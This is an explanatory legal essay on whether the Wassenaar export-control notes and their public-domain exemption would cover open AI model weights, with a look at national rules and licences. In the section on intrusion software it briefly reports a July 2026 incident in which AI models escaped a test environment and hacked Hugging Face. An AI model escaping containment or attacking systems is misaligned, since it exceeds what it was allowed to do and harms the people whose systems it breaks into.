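# Wassenaar's General Technology and General Software Notes and open AI models

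## What the Wassenaar lists control and what the two notes exempt

The Wassenaar Arrangement on Export Controls for Conventional Arms and Dual-Use Goods and Technologies is an agreement among 42 states about which items should need a government's permission to export. It is based in Vienna, and its members adopted its founding document, the Initial Elements, in July 1996. Its main product is two lists, which the participating states revise at a plenary meeting each December. One list covers munitions, and the other covers dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses, such as machine tools, lasers, sonar and encryption.

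The dual-use list opens with two short notes, the General Technology Note (GTN) and the General Software Note (GSN). They exempt whole classes of technology and software, even when a later entry covers them. One of those classes is material "in the public domain", which is relevant to open-weight AI models because anyone can download their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The lists have no entry for AI models as such, but if an entry did cover a set of weights, now or after a later revision, the notes would determine whether an open release was exempt.

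The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists the participants, which include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, India, Ukraine, Russia and every EU member except Cyprus. China does not take part. Decisions need consensus, so one state can block a change. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that a Russian veto kept several proposed items off the list, after which a growing number of states and the EU adopted their own controls on such items.

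The Wassenaar Arrangement is not legally binding. An entry on its lists applies to exporters only once a government writes it into national rules, and the date it takes effect may vary from state to state, according to the Arrangement's *Control Lists* page. According to a footnote in the Arrangement's *Munitions List* (2022), Russia and Ukraine regard that list as a reference list. So a country can require a licence for an item that is not on the common lists.

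### How an entry works

The dual-use list in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) has nine categories, from special materials to aerospace and propulsion. Category 5 has two parts, telecommunications and "information security", which covers encryption. Each category uses the same lettering: A for systems and components, B for test and production equipment, C for materials, D for software, and E for technology. Most D and E entries refer to hardware in A, B or C.

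Entry 1.B.1.a, for example, covers filament winding machines, which wind fibre into light, strong composite parts. The list controls such a machine if it coordinates its winding motions in three or more programmed axes and is specially designed to produce composite structures. Because 1.B lists the machine, entry 1.D.1 controls software specially designed for it, and 1.E.1 controls technology for developing or producing it.

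Sending a file counts as a transfer. In a statement of understanding printed with the lists, the participating states agree that national law should allow controls on transfers of listed software and technology by any means, including electronic media, fax or telephone.

A term in double quotation marks has the meaning given in the definitions at the back of the list, while the same word without the marks has its dictionary meaning.

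### The General Technology Note

"Technology" means "specific information necessary for the 'development', 'production' or 'use' of a product". It takes the form of technical data, such as blueprints, diagrams, models, formulae, tables and manuals, or technical assistance, such as training and consulting. "Development" covers everything before serial production, "production" covers every stage of making the product, and "use" ranges from installation and operation to repair and refurbishing. General knowledge of mechanics is not "technology", because the information must be specific and necessary for a product's development, production or use.

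The GTN controls the technology "required" for a listed item, meaning only the portion that is "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions". For the winding machine, this would include a method of keeping three axes in step but not instructions for welding the frame, even though the machine cannot be built without a frame. The control applies through the E entries in each category, which specify the kinds of know-how covered. Entry 1.E.1 covers development and production but not use.

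Technology that meets that test stays under control "even when applicable to any uncontrolled item". A firm that sends its three-axis method to a maker of simple two-axis winders is still exporting controlled technology. Without this rule, an exporter could avoid the controls by saying the technology was for an uncontrolled product.

Then come the releases.

The first exemption covers the minimum information someone needs to install, operate, maintain or repair an item, if the item is uncontrolled or a government has authorised its export. For example, a customer with a licensed machine can receive the manual without a second licence. Four technology entries, two in the materials category and two in the marine category, are excluded from this exemption but not from the others.

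The Wassenaar lists do not control technology "in the public domain", defined as technology or software "made available without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Copyright lawyers use the same phrase for works that nobody owns any longer, but under a note to Wassenaar's definition, copyright restrictions do not take an item out of the public domain. The test is whether people who receive the information may pass it on, though it is harder to decide which licence terms amount to a restriction.

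"Basic scientific research" is experimental or theoretical work whose main purpose is to learn something new about "fundamental principles" or observable facts, rather than to reach a particular practical goal. The definition does not require publication, so an unpublished laboratory notebook can qualify. A company's applied engineering report cannot, even if it is written in an academic style. Because the definition says "principally" and "primarily", research with some practical interest can still qualify, and each national authority has to judge whether it does.

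The last release covers the minimum information necessary for a patent application, which lets an inventor file abroad before anything is public.

The General Technology Note does not exempt technology merely because it is on general sale. If a firm offered its know-how to any buyer but required each one to sign a confidentiality agreement, the know-how would remain controlled.

### The General Software Note

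"Software" is a collection of one or more "programs" or "microprograms" that is "fixed in any tangible medium of expression". A "program" is a "sequence of instructions to carry out a process" in, or convertible into, a form that a computer can execute. A "microprogram" is a sequence of elementary instructions kept in special storage. These definitions all depend on instructions, which matters for model weights because a weights file consists of numbers.

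The GSN has three entries, and software that meets any one of them is off the lists.

Entry 1 covers software generally available to the public, meaning software that meets two conditions. It must be sold from stock at retail selling points without restriction, whether over the counter, by mail order, electronically or by telephone. It must also be designed for users to install without further substantial support from the supplier. A program that needs the vendor's engineers on site for a week to install it fails the second condition, even if anyone may buy it.

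Entry 2 consists of the words "in the public domain", with the definition already given. It contains no test of price, purpose or capability.

Entry 3 releases the minimum "object code" (the compiled form that a machine runs) necessary to install, operate, maintain or repair an item whose export a government has authorised. This release is narrower than the matching one in the GTN because it leaves out source code and does not mention uncontrolled items.

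The GSN has no counterpart to the GTN's exemption for basic research, so a scientist's unpublished code that fits a software entry is not exempt just because it came from such research. The participating states agree that a government may control source code either as software alone or as both software and technology. If a government controls it as both, the exporter has to satisfy both notes. Placing the code in the public domain satisfies both, while selling it at retail satisfies only the GSN.

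Information security software gets special treatment. Under the notes to entries 1 and 3, those entries do not release software controlled by Category 5 Part 2, but entry 2, the public-domain entry, has no such note. An encryption program on general sale therefore depends on whatever allowances Category 5 Part 2 itself makes, while one that anyone may copy and pass on is outside the lists altogether. The omission looks deliberate, since the drafters twice wrote the exclusion for the software that worried them most. This is the firmest protection the text gives open software, and the participating states would need consensus to withdraw it for another class of software, such as AI models.

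### Where the notes came from

Both notes come from the lists of COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which the Western allies used until 1994 to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. The statements of understanding attached to the notes still carry reference numbers from 1995, the year before Wassenaar's founders adopted the Initial Elements.

An EU list that EU Monitor reproduces, apparently an early one, has no exemption for patent applications and exempts minimum operating information only for the end-user who received the goods. The exemptions have since grown on both points.

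Encryption tested the exemptions in the 1990s, when governments regarded strong ciphers as military equipment and programmers were giving them away online. In December 1998 the participating states withdrew the retail exemption from encryption software but kept the public-domain exemption. The GNU Project, the free-software campaign, passed on a report that Denmark's Ministry of Commerce had told an administrator to stop offering the encryption program PGP for download. It also cited news that Australia had prohibited the export of free encryption software by changing the wording on "in the public domain" for its own purposes. Both reports are second-hand and undated, so they are weak evidence. But the Australian one, if accurate, shows the obvious way for the exemption to fail, which is for a single government to change the wording in its own rules while the common text stays the same.

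### A textbook, a trade secret and a boxed program

Suppose that three things leave a Wassenaar state on the same day, all of them about the three-axis winding machine in 1.B.1.a.

The textbook explains how to coordinate the axes in enough detail for a competent engineer to build the controller. This is "required" technology, since it is responsible for the feature that puts the machine on the list. It is still exempt from control because any reader may pass on what the book teaches. The publisher's copyright does not change this.

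The trade secret is a better method for the same task, described in a ten-page file that the manufacturer shows only to staff under a duty of confidence. Emailing the file to a factory abroad requires a licence, even if the factory makes only two-axis machines. If the manufacturer had put the file on its website for anyone to copy, the information would no longer be controlled, although it would be just as useful to a foreign weapons programme.

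The maker specially designed the boxed program to run the machine, so 1.D.1 applies. But entry 1 of the GSN releases the program because any customer can order it from a web shop and install it without help. If the maker started to vet customers before each sale, the release would no longer apply. Entry 1 does not release the source code, which the maker has kept and never offered for sale.

In none of the three cases does the danger of the content decide the outcome. Availability does.

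### Whether the notes reach the Munitions List

The GTN applies only to the Dual-Use List, because it refers to items "controlled in the Dual-Use List". Military technology is controlled under a separate entry, ML22, whose notes repeat the GTN's main provisions. Required technology stays controlled even when someone applies it to an unlisted item, and the same exemptions cover minimum information, the public domain, basic research and patent applications.

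The position on military software is less clear. Its entry, ML21, covers, among other things, software specially designed or modified for military offensive cyber operations, and has no public-domain note. The GSN appears under the heading of the dual-use list but begins "The Lists do not control", in the plural. The separate edition of the Munitions List does not print the GSN before its first entry, although its opening page says that the two lists belong together. The plural is the better guide to whether the GSN covers military software, because where the drafters meant the dual-use list alone, as in the GTN, they named it. At least one government agrees. The Australian Government's *Defence and Strategic Goods List 2021* (2021) applies the GSN to all its software controls, including military ones, but confines the GTN to Categories 1 to 9 of its dual-use part.

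### From the common text to national law

The Wassenaar list acquires legal force in the EU through Annex I of the dual-use regulation, which merges it with the lists of other export-control groups. The European Commission's *EU list of dual use items (Annex 1)* (2025) is binding and directly applicable in every member state. In it, the winding machine's entry 1.B.1 becomes 1B001. An older edition held by IPEX, the document exchange of the EU's parliaments, gives the GTN's releases in nearly the same words as Wassenaar and adds to the GSN that the note overrides any control within section D of Categories 0 to 9. On that wording, the exemption also covers software entries that the EU adds without a Wassenaar consensus.

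Such additions now happen. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the EU's September 2026 update included the Wassenaar decisions of 2025 and additional commitments that member states had accepted within the Arrangement. The update came about nine months after the plenary, which is the usual delay. Global Affairs Canada publishes an edition of its guide to Canada's controls that goes only as far as the Wassenaar list of December 2023.

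The current Wassenaar edition dates from December 2025, three years after the one quoted above. The evidence that the two notes have not changed since then is good for most of that period but weaker for the end of it. The EU's *Summary of Amendments to Regulation (EU) 2021/821 for 2024* and *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) both report no amendments to the general notes, and the second covers the Wassenaar list of December 2024. This evidence is indirect because the summaries track the EU's text, and the entry on the general notes does not cover the definitions. For December 2025, there is the plenary chair's statement, which mentions lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites but not the notes, and does not claim to be complete. The next regular plenary is in December 2026, and any change it makes to the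 notes will bind exporters only as each government copies it into law.

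## Whether any list entry covers model weights

The exemptions in the General Technology Note (GTN) and the General Software Note (GSN) matter only if a list entry would otherwise control a model's weights. If no entry covers them, the developer can send them abroad, openly or privately, without relying on either note.

### AI in the lists

No Wassenaar entry names AI models or model weights. In the computer category of the Wassenaar Arrangement's 2022 list, the word "weights" appears only in a technical note on neural computers. That note describes hardware that can adjust the connections between its own computing components, rather than a file of trained numbers.

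Published accounts of later revisions mention no entry that comes closer to covering model weights. Akin's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (2025), a law firm's summary of the EU update that incorporated the 2024 Wassenaar changes, lists quantum computers, chipmaking equipment, advanced computing circuits and 3D printers, among other things. The Brussels Times reports that the 2026 update added more chipmaking equipment and circuits. These accounts are indirect evidence about the Wassenaar text, but they would have featured a new control on AI models prominently.

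Model weights could therefore be covered only indirectly. Most software and technology entries cover whatever serves some listed item, and a set of weights could fall under one of these entries if weights count as "software" or "technology".

### Software, technology or neither

On one view, a model is "software" and its weights are a very large table of constants. Weights do nothing until a program loads them and runs its input through them, and the program is useless without them. Ordinary programs also contain tables of constants, which people don't usually treat as separate from the program.

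The argument that weights are "technology" starts from the definition of technical data, which gives models, formulae and tables as examples. In a 2026 analysis for SIPRI, Kolja Brockmann concludes that the definition could conceivably include algorithms, training data and fully trained models. The word "models" is weak support for this, since it appears between diagrams and formulae and more naturally means an engineer's model. A better argument is that weights hold what training extracted from the data, so anyone who receives them can reproduce the working system without repeating the training. But "technology" must be information necessary for developing, producing or using a product, and weights look more like the product.

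Weights may also be neither "software" nor "technology". They are numbers rather than a sequence of instructions, and no engineer can learn how to build anything by reading them. This reading keeps weights off the current lists, but it is risky for open developers to rely on because the two notes exempt only software and technology. If governments later listed weights as another kind of item, the public-domain exemption, as currently worded, would not cover them.

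"Software" seems the best fit for a release that bundles weights with the code to run them. Brockmann leaves both classifications open.

Whether weights count as software or technology hardly matters for an open-weight model, because the public-domain exemption covers both. It matters a good deal for other models. For example, a company that sells weights from a web shop to any buyer can use the general-sale exemption only if the weights are software, while a university laboratory that keeps its weights private can use the basic-research exemption only if they are technology. The test for control also differs, because most of the relevant entries cover software "specially designed or modified" for a listed item and technology "required" for one.

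### When a model acquires a controlled purpose

The lists define "required" but not "specially designed", and SIPRI's analysis finds that states apply the undefined phrase with differing strictness.

Brockmann suggests looking for signs of purpose at each stage of development. Developers set goals for the model, gather and prepare data, choose a learning method and the classifiers that will sort the input, and train the model to optimise its weights. The basic learning algorithms have so many uses that in most cases they would not be "required", even where the finished model is controlled. Raw training data does not enable any particular use either. But as people select, label and augment the data, it increasingly reflects the model's intended use, and the choice of classifiers narrows the purpose further. Many arms producers build or commission their own data sets, which makes the purpose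 easier to prove.

This works well for a system trained to recognise tanks, but less well for a language model, because its developer trains it on text about many subjects and may add a specific purpose only at the end, by fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). Brockmann accepts this limit, noting that off-the-shelf models built for many uses may still end up in weapons, but that controls on all of them would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

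He therefore wants governments to publish guidance on when a model meets the "required" and "specially designed" tests, and state which end uses should trigger controls, such as integration into fully autonomous weapons. He also proposes new Wassenaar or EU entries for specific sensitive technologies such as facial recognition, with technical parameters that would make the related data and models easier to classify. None of these proposals would add general-purpose weights to a control list.

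### Three models

No list entry covers a general-purpose language model. Such a model may explain composite manufacturing, write code and help an engineer with the three-axis winding machine in entry 1.B.1.a, but nobody specially designed it for that machine, and it is not peculiarly responsible for the machine's controlled feature. Its developer could therefore email the weights to a customer abroad under a confidentiality agreement without needing a licence under the lists. However, an answer from the model that set out an unpublished three-axis method might itself be controlled technology.

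Suppose the machine's manufacturer fine-tunes the same model on its confidential design files to design new winding machines of the listed type. Entry 1.D.1 covers software specially designed or modified for developing the machine, and fine-tuning for that purpose is a modification in any ordinary sense. If an authority called the weights technology instead, it would have to show that they were responsible for the three-axis coordination, and training on the files that describe the coordination would be good evidence. A model tuned to design high-performance computers raises the same question under 4.D.1.b, which covers software for developing computers above a set speed. These are the models for which an exemption matters, because the manufacturer needs a licence to send the weights to a foreign partner unless they are in the public domain.

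The hardest case is a model that writes exploits, code that uses a software flaw to break into a system. Wassenaar's term is "intrusion software", roughly software that evades or defeats a device's defences to take data or run outside instructions. Entry 4.D.4 controls software specially designed or modified to generate, command or deliver intrusion software, and 4.E.1.c controls technology for developing it, but the lists do not control intrusion software itself.

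Entry 4.D.4 uses the word "generation", which describes what a language model does, although the drafters almost certainly did not have one in mind. A general model that is good at writing exploits still falls outside 4.D.4, because it was not designed for that purpose. A model fine-tuned to produce working exploits, or an agent built around one, probably falls inside. Entry 4.E.1.c is looser because it omits the words "according to the General Technology Note", which bring the "required" test into the neighbouring technology entries. A strict authority could apply 4.E.1.c to weights that it regarded as technology, though it would still have to explain how a general model is "specific information".

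The exceptions for defensive work are narrow. A note to the technology entries takes "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" out of 4.E.1.a and 4.E.1.c. In substance, both terms mean sharing information with the people who have to fix a flaw or deal with an attack. Entry 4.D.4 has an exception only for software updates that the system's owner has authorised, so if weights are software, a defensive purpose does not exempt them from control. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Commercial models' safeguards blocked the investigation, so Hugging Face used an open-weight Chinese model, GLM 5.2, to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The incident-response exception covers findings that a company in that position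 sends to other victims, but not the model that produced them.

The computer category makes no exception to the public-domain exemption, so neither 4.D.4 nor 4.E.1.c applies to model weights that are in the public domain, even those of a model built specifically to write exploits.

### Catch-all controls

Governments can still restrict the export of a model that no entry covers. Catch-all controls require a licence for unlisted items because of their destination or intended use. According to SIPRI's analysis, the usual triggers are an end use in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their delivery systems, and a military end use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. The EU has another trigger for cyber-surveillance, which SIPRI thinks might extend to facial recognition and to the vulnerability scanners that both defenders and attackers use. National laws build on these triggers.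 Bulgaria, for example, requires authorisation for unlisted items that meet the conditions of Articles 4, 5, 9 or 10 of the EU regulation, according to the Official Journal of the European Union (2026).

The text of the EU regulation suggests that public-domain status does not exempt software from a catch-all. The EU's version of the GSN overrides controls within section D of the list's categories, while the catch-alls are in the regulation's articles and apply to items that the list leaves out. The argument for exemption is stronger for technology, because the GTN provides more broadly that "controls do not apply" to technology in the public domain, and this is the only point on which an open developer might prefer its release to count as technology rather than software. Even so, the GTN belongs to the list, and the safer reading is that it qualifies only the list.

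The answer is probably similar under British law, because it keeps an assimilated version of the EU's dual-use regulation. The UK government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025) notes that the current EU regulation applies in Northern Ireland. But an exception in the UK's own Export Control Order could change the result for a particular transfer.

In practice, catch-all controls are poorly suited to open releases, whatever the notes provide. They depend on what the exporter knows, or what an authority has told it, about a dangerous use or recipient. A developer who posts weights publicly usually doesn't know who will receive them, unlike one who emails them to a missile laboratory. An authority that feared a particular release could warn the developer, but it would have to do so before the upload, because a licence requirement cannot recall copies that have already been downloaded.

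### How an entry could be added

Adding model weights to the Wassenaar list would require the agreement of all 42 participating states. Akin reports that Russia has consistently vetoed additions since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The plenaries have continued to amend the lists, and SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* records incremental updates in 2025, so EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025) goes a little too far in describing progress as effectively stalled. The blocked items were ones Western governments considered strategically sensitive, such as quantum computers and advanced chipmaking tools. A proposal to control frontier AI models would fall into the same category.

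Other governments have bypassed the veto. Article 17(1) of the EU dual-use regulation lets the European Commission amend the EU list in line with commitments that member states have accepted in the export-control regimes. In 2025 the Commission interpreted these to include commitments to control items that the regimes had not yet listed. According to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*, these items form a new "500 series", in force since 15 November 2025, in which 4A506 covers quantum computers. France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden had already adopted their own national lists, and the UK added similar 500-series entries in December 2025.

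None of the additions these accounts describe is an AI model, but one could now be added without Russia's agreement. The Commission would first need member states to commit to such a control, whereas a single government could act alone, as the United States did with its entry 4E091 before repealing it. If the EU put weights among its software entries, the public-domain exemption would still apply unless the drafters wrote an exclusion, so open developers should check for one first in any future proposal.

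### China's draft controls

The strongest open-weight models come from China, which is outside the Arrangement and can restrict them on its own. In July 2026, Uren noted reports that Beijing was considering export controls on new open-weight models, and suspected that releases of highly capable ones were coming to an end.

A milder proposal followed. On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries published a draft, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (MOFCOM, 2026), that would add 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. Chan (2026) reports in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* that the draft could restrict models with 2 trillion or more parameters (roughly the number of weights) or with certain world-leading capabilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are both above that size.

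The draft has its own public-domain exemption, which covers technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. A new open release of a restricted model would need only an automatic licence. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) quotes a ministry spokesperson as saying that exporters could in effect file and export at once. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would require a licence, but providing access through an app or a programming interface would not. The draft would also prohibit the export of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict the export of technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery, whereas Wassenaar's intrusion-software entries do not name AI.

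Under an interim rule, exporters have had to register since 16 October before they transfer or license the listed technologies abroad. ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) relays a report from an account affiliated with the state broadcaster that the AI companies DeepSeek and MiniMax have completed registration for open release and overseas licensing. On 2 November, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed. The comment period ended on 15 November, and no final catalogue seems to have appeared by early December. If the ministries adopt the draft as it stands, large open releases will probably continue, but the government will know about each one beforehand and could later stop granting the licences automatically.

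## When an open release counts as being in the public domain

If governments listed a set of weights, as software or as technology, an open release would be exempt only if it met the definition of "in the public domain". The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) copies the Wassenaar wording, which defines such an item as one that "has been made available without restrictions upon its further dissemination". So somebody must already have made the weights available, and the people who receive them must be free to pass them on.

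### Limits on sharing and limits on use

The definition concerns dissemination, so restrictions on how people use the weights should not matter. For example, a licence that bans medical use still meets the definition if it lets anyone copy and share the file. A ban on sharing seems to disqualify a release, even if the licence allows every use.

If a textbook marked "all rights reserved" is exempt under the copyright note, weights whose licence bans copying purely on copyright grounds should be exempt too. The note does not mention confidentiality agreements, security classifications or terms that a customer accepts by contract. Copyright differs from a contract in that it binds even a stranger who finds a copy of the file and has agreed to nothing.

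Most AI licences are both a copyright permission and a contract. Whether copyright protects weights is unsettled, because a training program, not a human author, sets the numbers. If it does not, a licence can limit sharing only as a contract, and the copyright note does not cover contractual limits. A developer who wants the exemption is therefore much safer granting an unconditional right to redistribute.

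On its broadest reading, the copyright note would also let a company send listed weights to a single foreign customer under an ordinary copyright licence and call them public. The natural way to prevent this is to read "made available" as "made available to the public". The definition does not include "to the public", but the UK government's guidance for universities, *Export controls applying to academic research*, applies the same limit, treating research as public only after it has been "published and accessible to the public".

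### Permissive and community licences

GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that Hugging Face used after the July 2026 break-in, is about as clear a case of a public-domain release as exists. The MIT licence on its Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.2*, lets anyone "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" copies if they keep the copyright and permission notices. Keeping the notices does not limit who may receive the file, and it is a copyright condition anyway. The GNU Project took a similar view of free software in general. It said Wassenaar seemed to mean something like free software by "public domain", but that no lawyer had checked this interpretation.

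GLM-5.2 is in the public domain, so a German company could send it to a customer abroad even if a list entry covered it. The weakest premise behind this conclusion is that weights are software or technology. A developer in a Wassenaar state would face a further problem when first uploading a model, which a company passing on an already public model does not face.

Meta's Llama licences are harder. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) grants a right to distribute the weights, but with several conditions:

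- Anyone who redistributes them must include the agreement and an attribution notice, and display "Built with Llama".
- A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out has no rights at all unless Meta grants them.
- Use must comply with the law, including trade law, and with a separate use policy.
- Meta can terminate the agreement for a breach, after which the licensee must delete the weights.

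Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* bans military, nuclear and espionage uses, among others. These are mostly limits on use, which do not count under the definition, but the licensee also promises not to "allow others" to use the model in those ways. That promise could stop a licensee from knowingly giving the weights to an arms maker, which would be a limit on sharing. The trade-law condition should not count as a limit on sharing, because it only repeats duties that exporters already have.

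The user threshold and a regional exclusion are more serious. For multimodal models, which handle images or other media as well as text, the use policy withholds the licence's main rights, including distribution, from individuals and companies based in the EU. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, a business based elsewhere may still distribute products containing these models in the EU, but its EU affiliates may not take part in developing or distributing them. Meta therefore gives no right to share these models to exporters in the EU, who are the ones who would rely on the EU's public-domain exemption.

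Llama 4 probably still counts as being in the public domain. Copyright owners ordinarily withhold permission to copy, and a textbook publisher withholds it from everybody. The weakest part of this argument is its assumption that Llama 4's limits rest on copyright alone. Users also accept the agreement as a contract, by clicking "I Accept" or using the weights, and the duty to delete the weights looks contractual.

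An authority could also apply a stricter test than the one in the text. *Open and controlled* (2026), an analysis by the French open-source consultancy inno³, describes the EU exemption as requiring that use be unrestricted. The definition does not include that requirement, but Llama would plainly fail it if an authority applied it.

Meta has since avoided the problem for at least one newer model, Muse Glimmer, which it released in August 2026 under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence (Meta, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, 2026). In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, Willison (2026) called this a step up from the "janky" Llama licences.

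### Gated, research-only, leaked and hosted models

Some developers ask people to identify themselves before downloading, and some approve each request by hand. Imperial College London advises its researchers that material is not in the public domain if it "needs to be registered for", if access is limited to certain persons, or if people have to buy it from a supplier who controls its supply. The University of Cambridge gives much the same list. Both lists are compliance advice rather than law, and they are stricter than the definition, which excludes material only for restrictions on what happens after someone has the file.

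If the developer chooses who gets the weights, the release is not in the public domain, because the public does not have access to them. An access form that approves everyone automatically is closer to a web shop's checkout page, so a release that uses one ought to qualify. Both conclusions depend on reading "to the public" into the definition. A British exporter who followed the universities' advice would assume that even the release with automatic approval did not qualify. Restricted access may also be temporary, because an approved user can post a copy that anyone can download if the licence allows redistribution.

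A "research-only" licence can restrict either how the weights are used or who can receive them. If anyone may download and share the weights, but only for use in research, the release counts as being in the public domain. If recipients may share them only with other researchers, it probably doesn't. A developer could challenge that second conclusion under the copyright note by arguing that the condition is merely part of a copyright permission.

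The main question for leaked weights is whether an unlawful release can put them in the public domain. The definition does not require the owner to have made the item available, so a literal reader could say that weights circulating on thousands of computers "have been made available" even if they were stolen. Imperial advises that the exemption does not cover material released in breach of a statutory prohibition, such as classified documents. Leaking listed weights abroad without a licence would be such a breach. A company should therefore treat leaked weights as controlled, but the claim that they can never become public gets weaker as copies multiply, because a licence requirement then protects very little.

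A model that people can reach only through a hosted service is not in the public domain, however many people use it, because users receive its answers while the weights stay on the company's servers. GLM-5.2 was in this position for three days. According to Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, Z.ai offered the model to paying subscribers on 13 June and released the weights on 16 June. In between, the public-domain exemption would not have covered a transfer of the weights to a foreign data centre. The company needs an exemption for the weights only if they cross a border.

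### Can a download be "sold from stock"?

If the weights are software, a developer whose release fails the public-domain test might try the general-sale exemption. A paid download could qualify, because the GSN includes electronic transactions and a file on a server is always in stock. But the sale has to be "without restriction", so a seller who turned away EU buyers or vetted customers would have trouble qualifying.

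Installation is less of an obstacle than the size of these models suggests, because the GSN's test for installation is whether the user needs substantial support from the supplier, not how much hardware the user needs. GLM-5.2 takes up 1.51 terabytes and needs expensive hardware, but its Hugging Face page gives the few commands needed to download and run it.

A free download fits the mass-market exemption badly because the exemption covers software that is "sold". Authorities might accept a price of zero, but the word weighs against that reading. French encryption law has a similar exemption for mass-market products, which also requires the seller to advertise a price, and inno³ considers it incompatible on its face with open-source software. This hardly matters for a free model that users may redistribute, because the public-domain exemption already covers it. But free models whose contracts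 forbid sharing may qualify for neither exemption.

### Can a model be basic scientific research?

If weights are technology, the basic-research exemption could apply, provided that the work was "principally" a search for fundamental knowledge.

The UK government's guidance for academics defines basic research more narrowly than its own control list does. The guidance requires that the research be done "solely" to add to human knowledge, with no specific short-term practical aim and no specific technical problem to solve. It suggests Technology Readiness Levels 1 to 3 as a rough guide, which are the bottom of a nine-point scale from basic principles to a proven working system. It also treats a peer-reviewed article as a useful sign of basic research if the article is the only intended output.

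A company that trains a model to sell access to it has a practical aim, so it fails both the British and Wassenaar tests. A university that trains a small network to study how such systems acquire grammar probably passes both, if it intends to produce only a paper. A university model for designing better composite parts fails the British test and very likely the Wassenaar one, even if the academics who build it learn something fundamental. Most released models are products or are meant to be useful, so this exemption will cover few of them.

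### The first upload

The phrase "has been made available" is in the past tense, so it does not cover an item that is about to be published. The transfer that publishes the item may therefore need a licence.

The UK government explicitly takes this view. Under wording it added to its guidance in August 2024 (WorldECR 2024), a researcher needs an export licence to send controlled work abroad for peer review or publication, until the work is published. A British laboratory with listed weights would therefore need a licence to upload them to a foreign repository or to send them to foreign testers before release. Once the weights were public, anyone could send them anywhere without a licence. The guidance also cites section 8 of the Export Control Act 2002, which lets ministers regulate making information generally available only as far as necessary. A developer could challenge the rule on that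 basis but would still have to comply with it.

The opposing argument is that publication and export happen at the same time, so the exemption should apply to both. Otherwise it would protect everyone who repeats information but not the person who first makes it public. This is a sensible view of the exemption's purpose, but it doesn't fit well with the tense of the verb. Accepting it would also let a company escape the controls on any listed item by posting it online. According to Imperial's advice, publishing controlled material to circumvent the controls may be a criminal offence.

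### The Dutch bird-flu case

The court case that has come closest to settling these questions concerned the H5N1 bird-flu virus. Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, and wanted to publish the work in *Science*. The virus was on the EU's control list because of the Australia Group, the export-control regime for chemical and biological materials, rather than Wassenaar, but the exemptions at issue had the same wording as Wassenaar's.

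The Dutch government held that sending detailed information about the virus out of the EU required a permit. CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* reported that the government had already issued one, under strict conditions, so that a small group of experts could discuss the work at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012. Fouchier at first planned to publish without applying for a permit. A ministry spokeswoman said he could face up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000, according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He then applied under protest, received the permit on 27 April 2012 and published.

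Erasmus went to court over the principle. It argued that the study was basic research, because Fouchier wanted to understand how the virus passes between mammals, and that his methods were already in the public domain. On 20 September 2013 the district court in Haarlem rejected both arguments. The court considered making the virus airborne "a practical goal", according to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. It also held that the techniques were public but that Fouchier had combined them to get a new result, according to *Don't let fear of bioweapons kill off science* (2013), a commentary that called the judgment "near-comic".

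In 2015 the appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the judgment without deciding whether either exemption applied, because Erasmus already had its licence and there was no dispute for the lower court to settle. Slides hosted by UNODA (2021), the UN's disarmament office, date the ruling to 22 June, while Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) gives 15 July and adds that the Dutch government believed the proceedings had vindicated it. Virologists disagreed, and the European Society for Virology (ESV, 2015) again argued in a letter that both exemptions applied. Charatsis's study of the affair, *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*, found that the reach of the basic-research exemption was contentious in both Europe and the United States.

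Although the 2013 reasoning is therefore not a precedent, it shows how a judge might think about a model. Developers train models largely on public text, often with public methods, and the weights are a new result of combining the two. Under the Haarlem court's approach, unpublished weights would not be in the public domain just because the text and methods were. The court also treated the immediate technical objective as the aim of the research, even though the scientist pursued that objective for the sake of understanding. A laboratory that built an exploit-writing model to study how such models work could lose the basic-research exemption in the same way.

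The Dutch episode also shows that a government can require a license for publication itself, with prison as the penalty for publishing without one, without a court ever making a final ruling on whether the government was right.

Japan deals with the first-publication problem in its ministerial order on technology transfers, which exempts both technology that is already public and transfers made to publish technology, such as sending a manuscript to a journal or conference. The purpose of such a transfer must be to let an unspecified number of people obtain or read the technology, and the order excludes publication that is really a way to supply a particular recipient. The first upload of an open-weight model would fit this rule comfortably. Although Japan and the UK implement the same Wassenaar exemption, laboratories in the two countries could therefore face different requirements for releasing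 identical listed weights.

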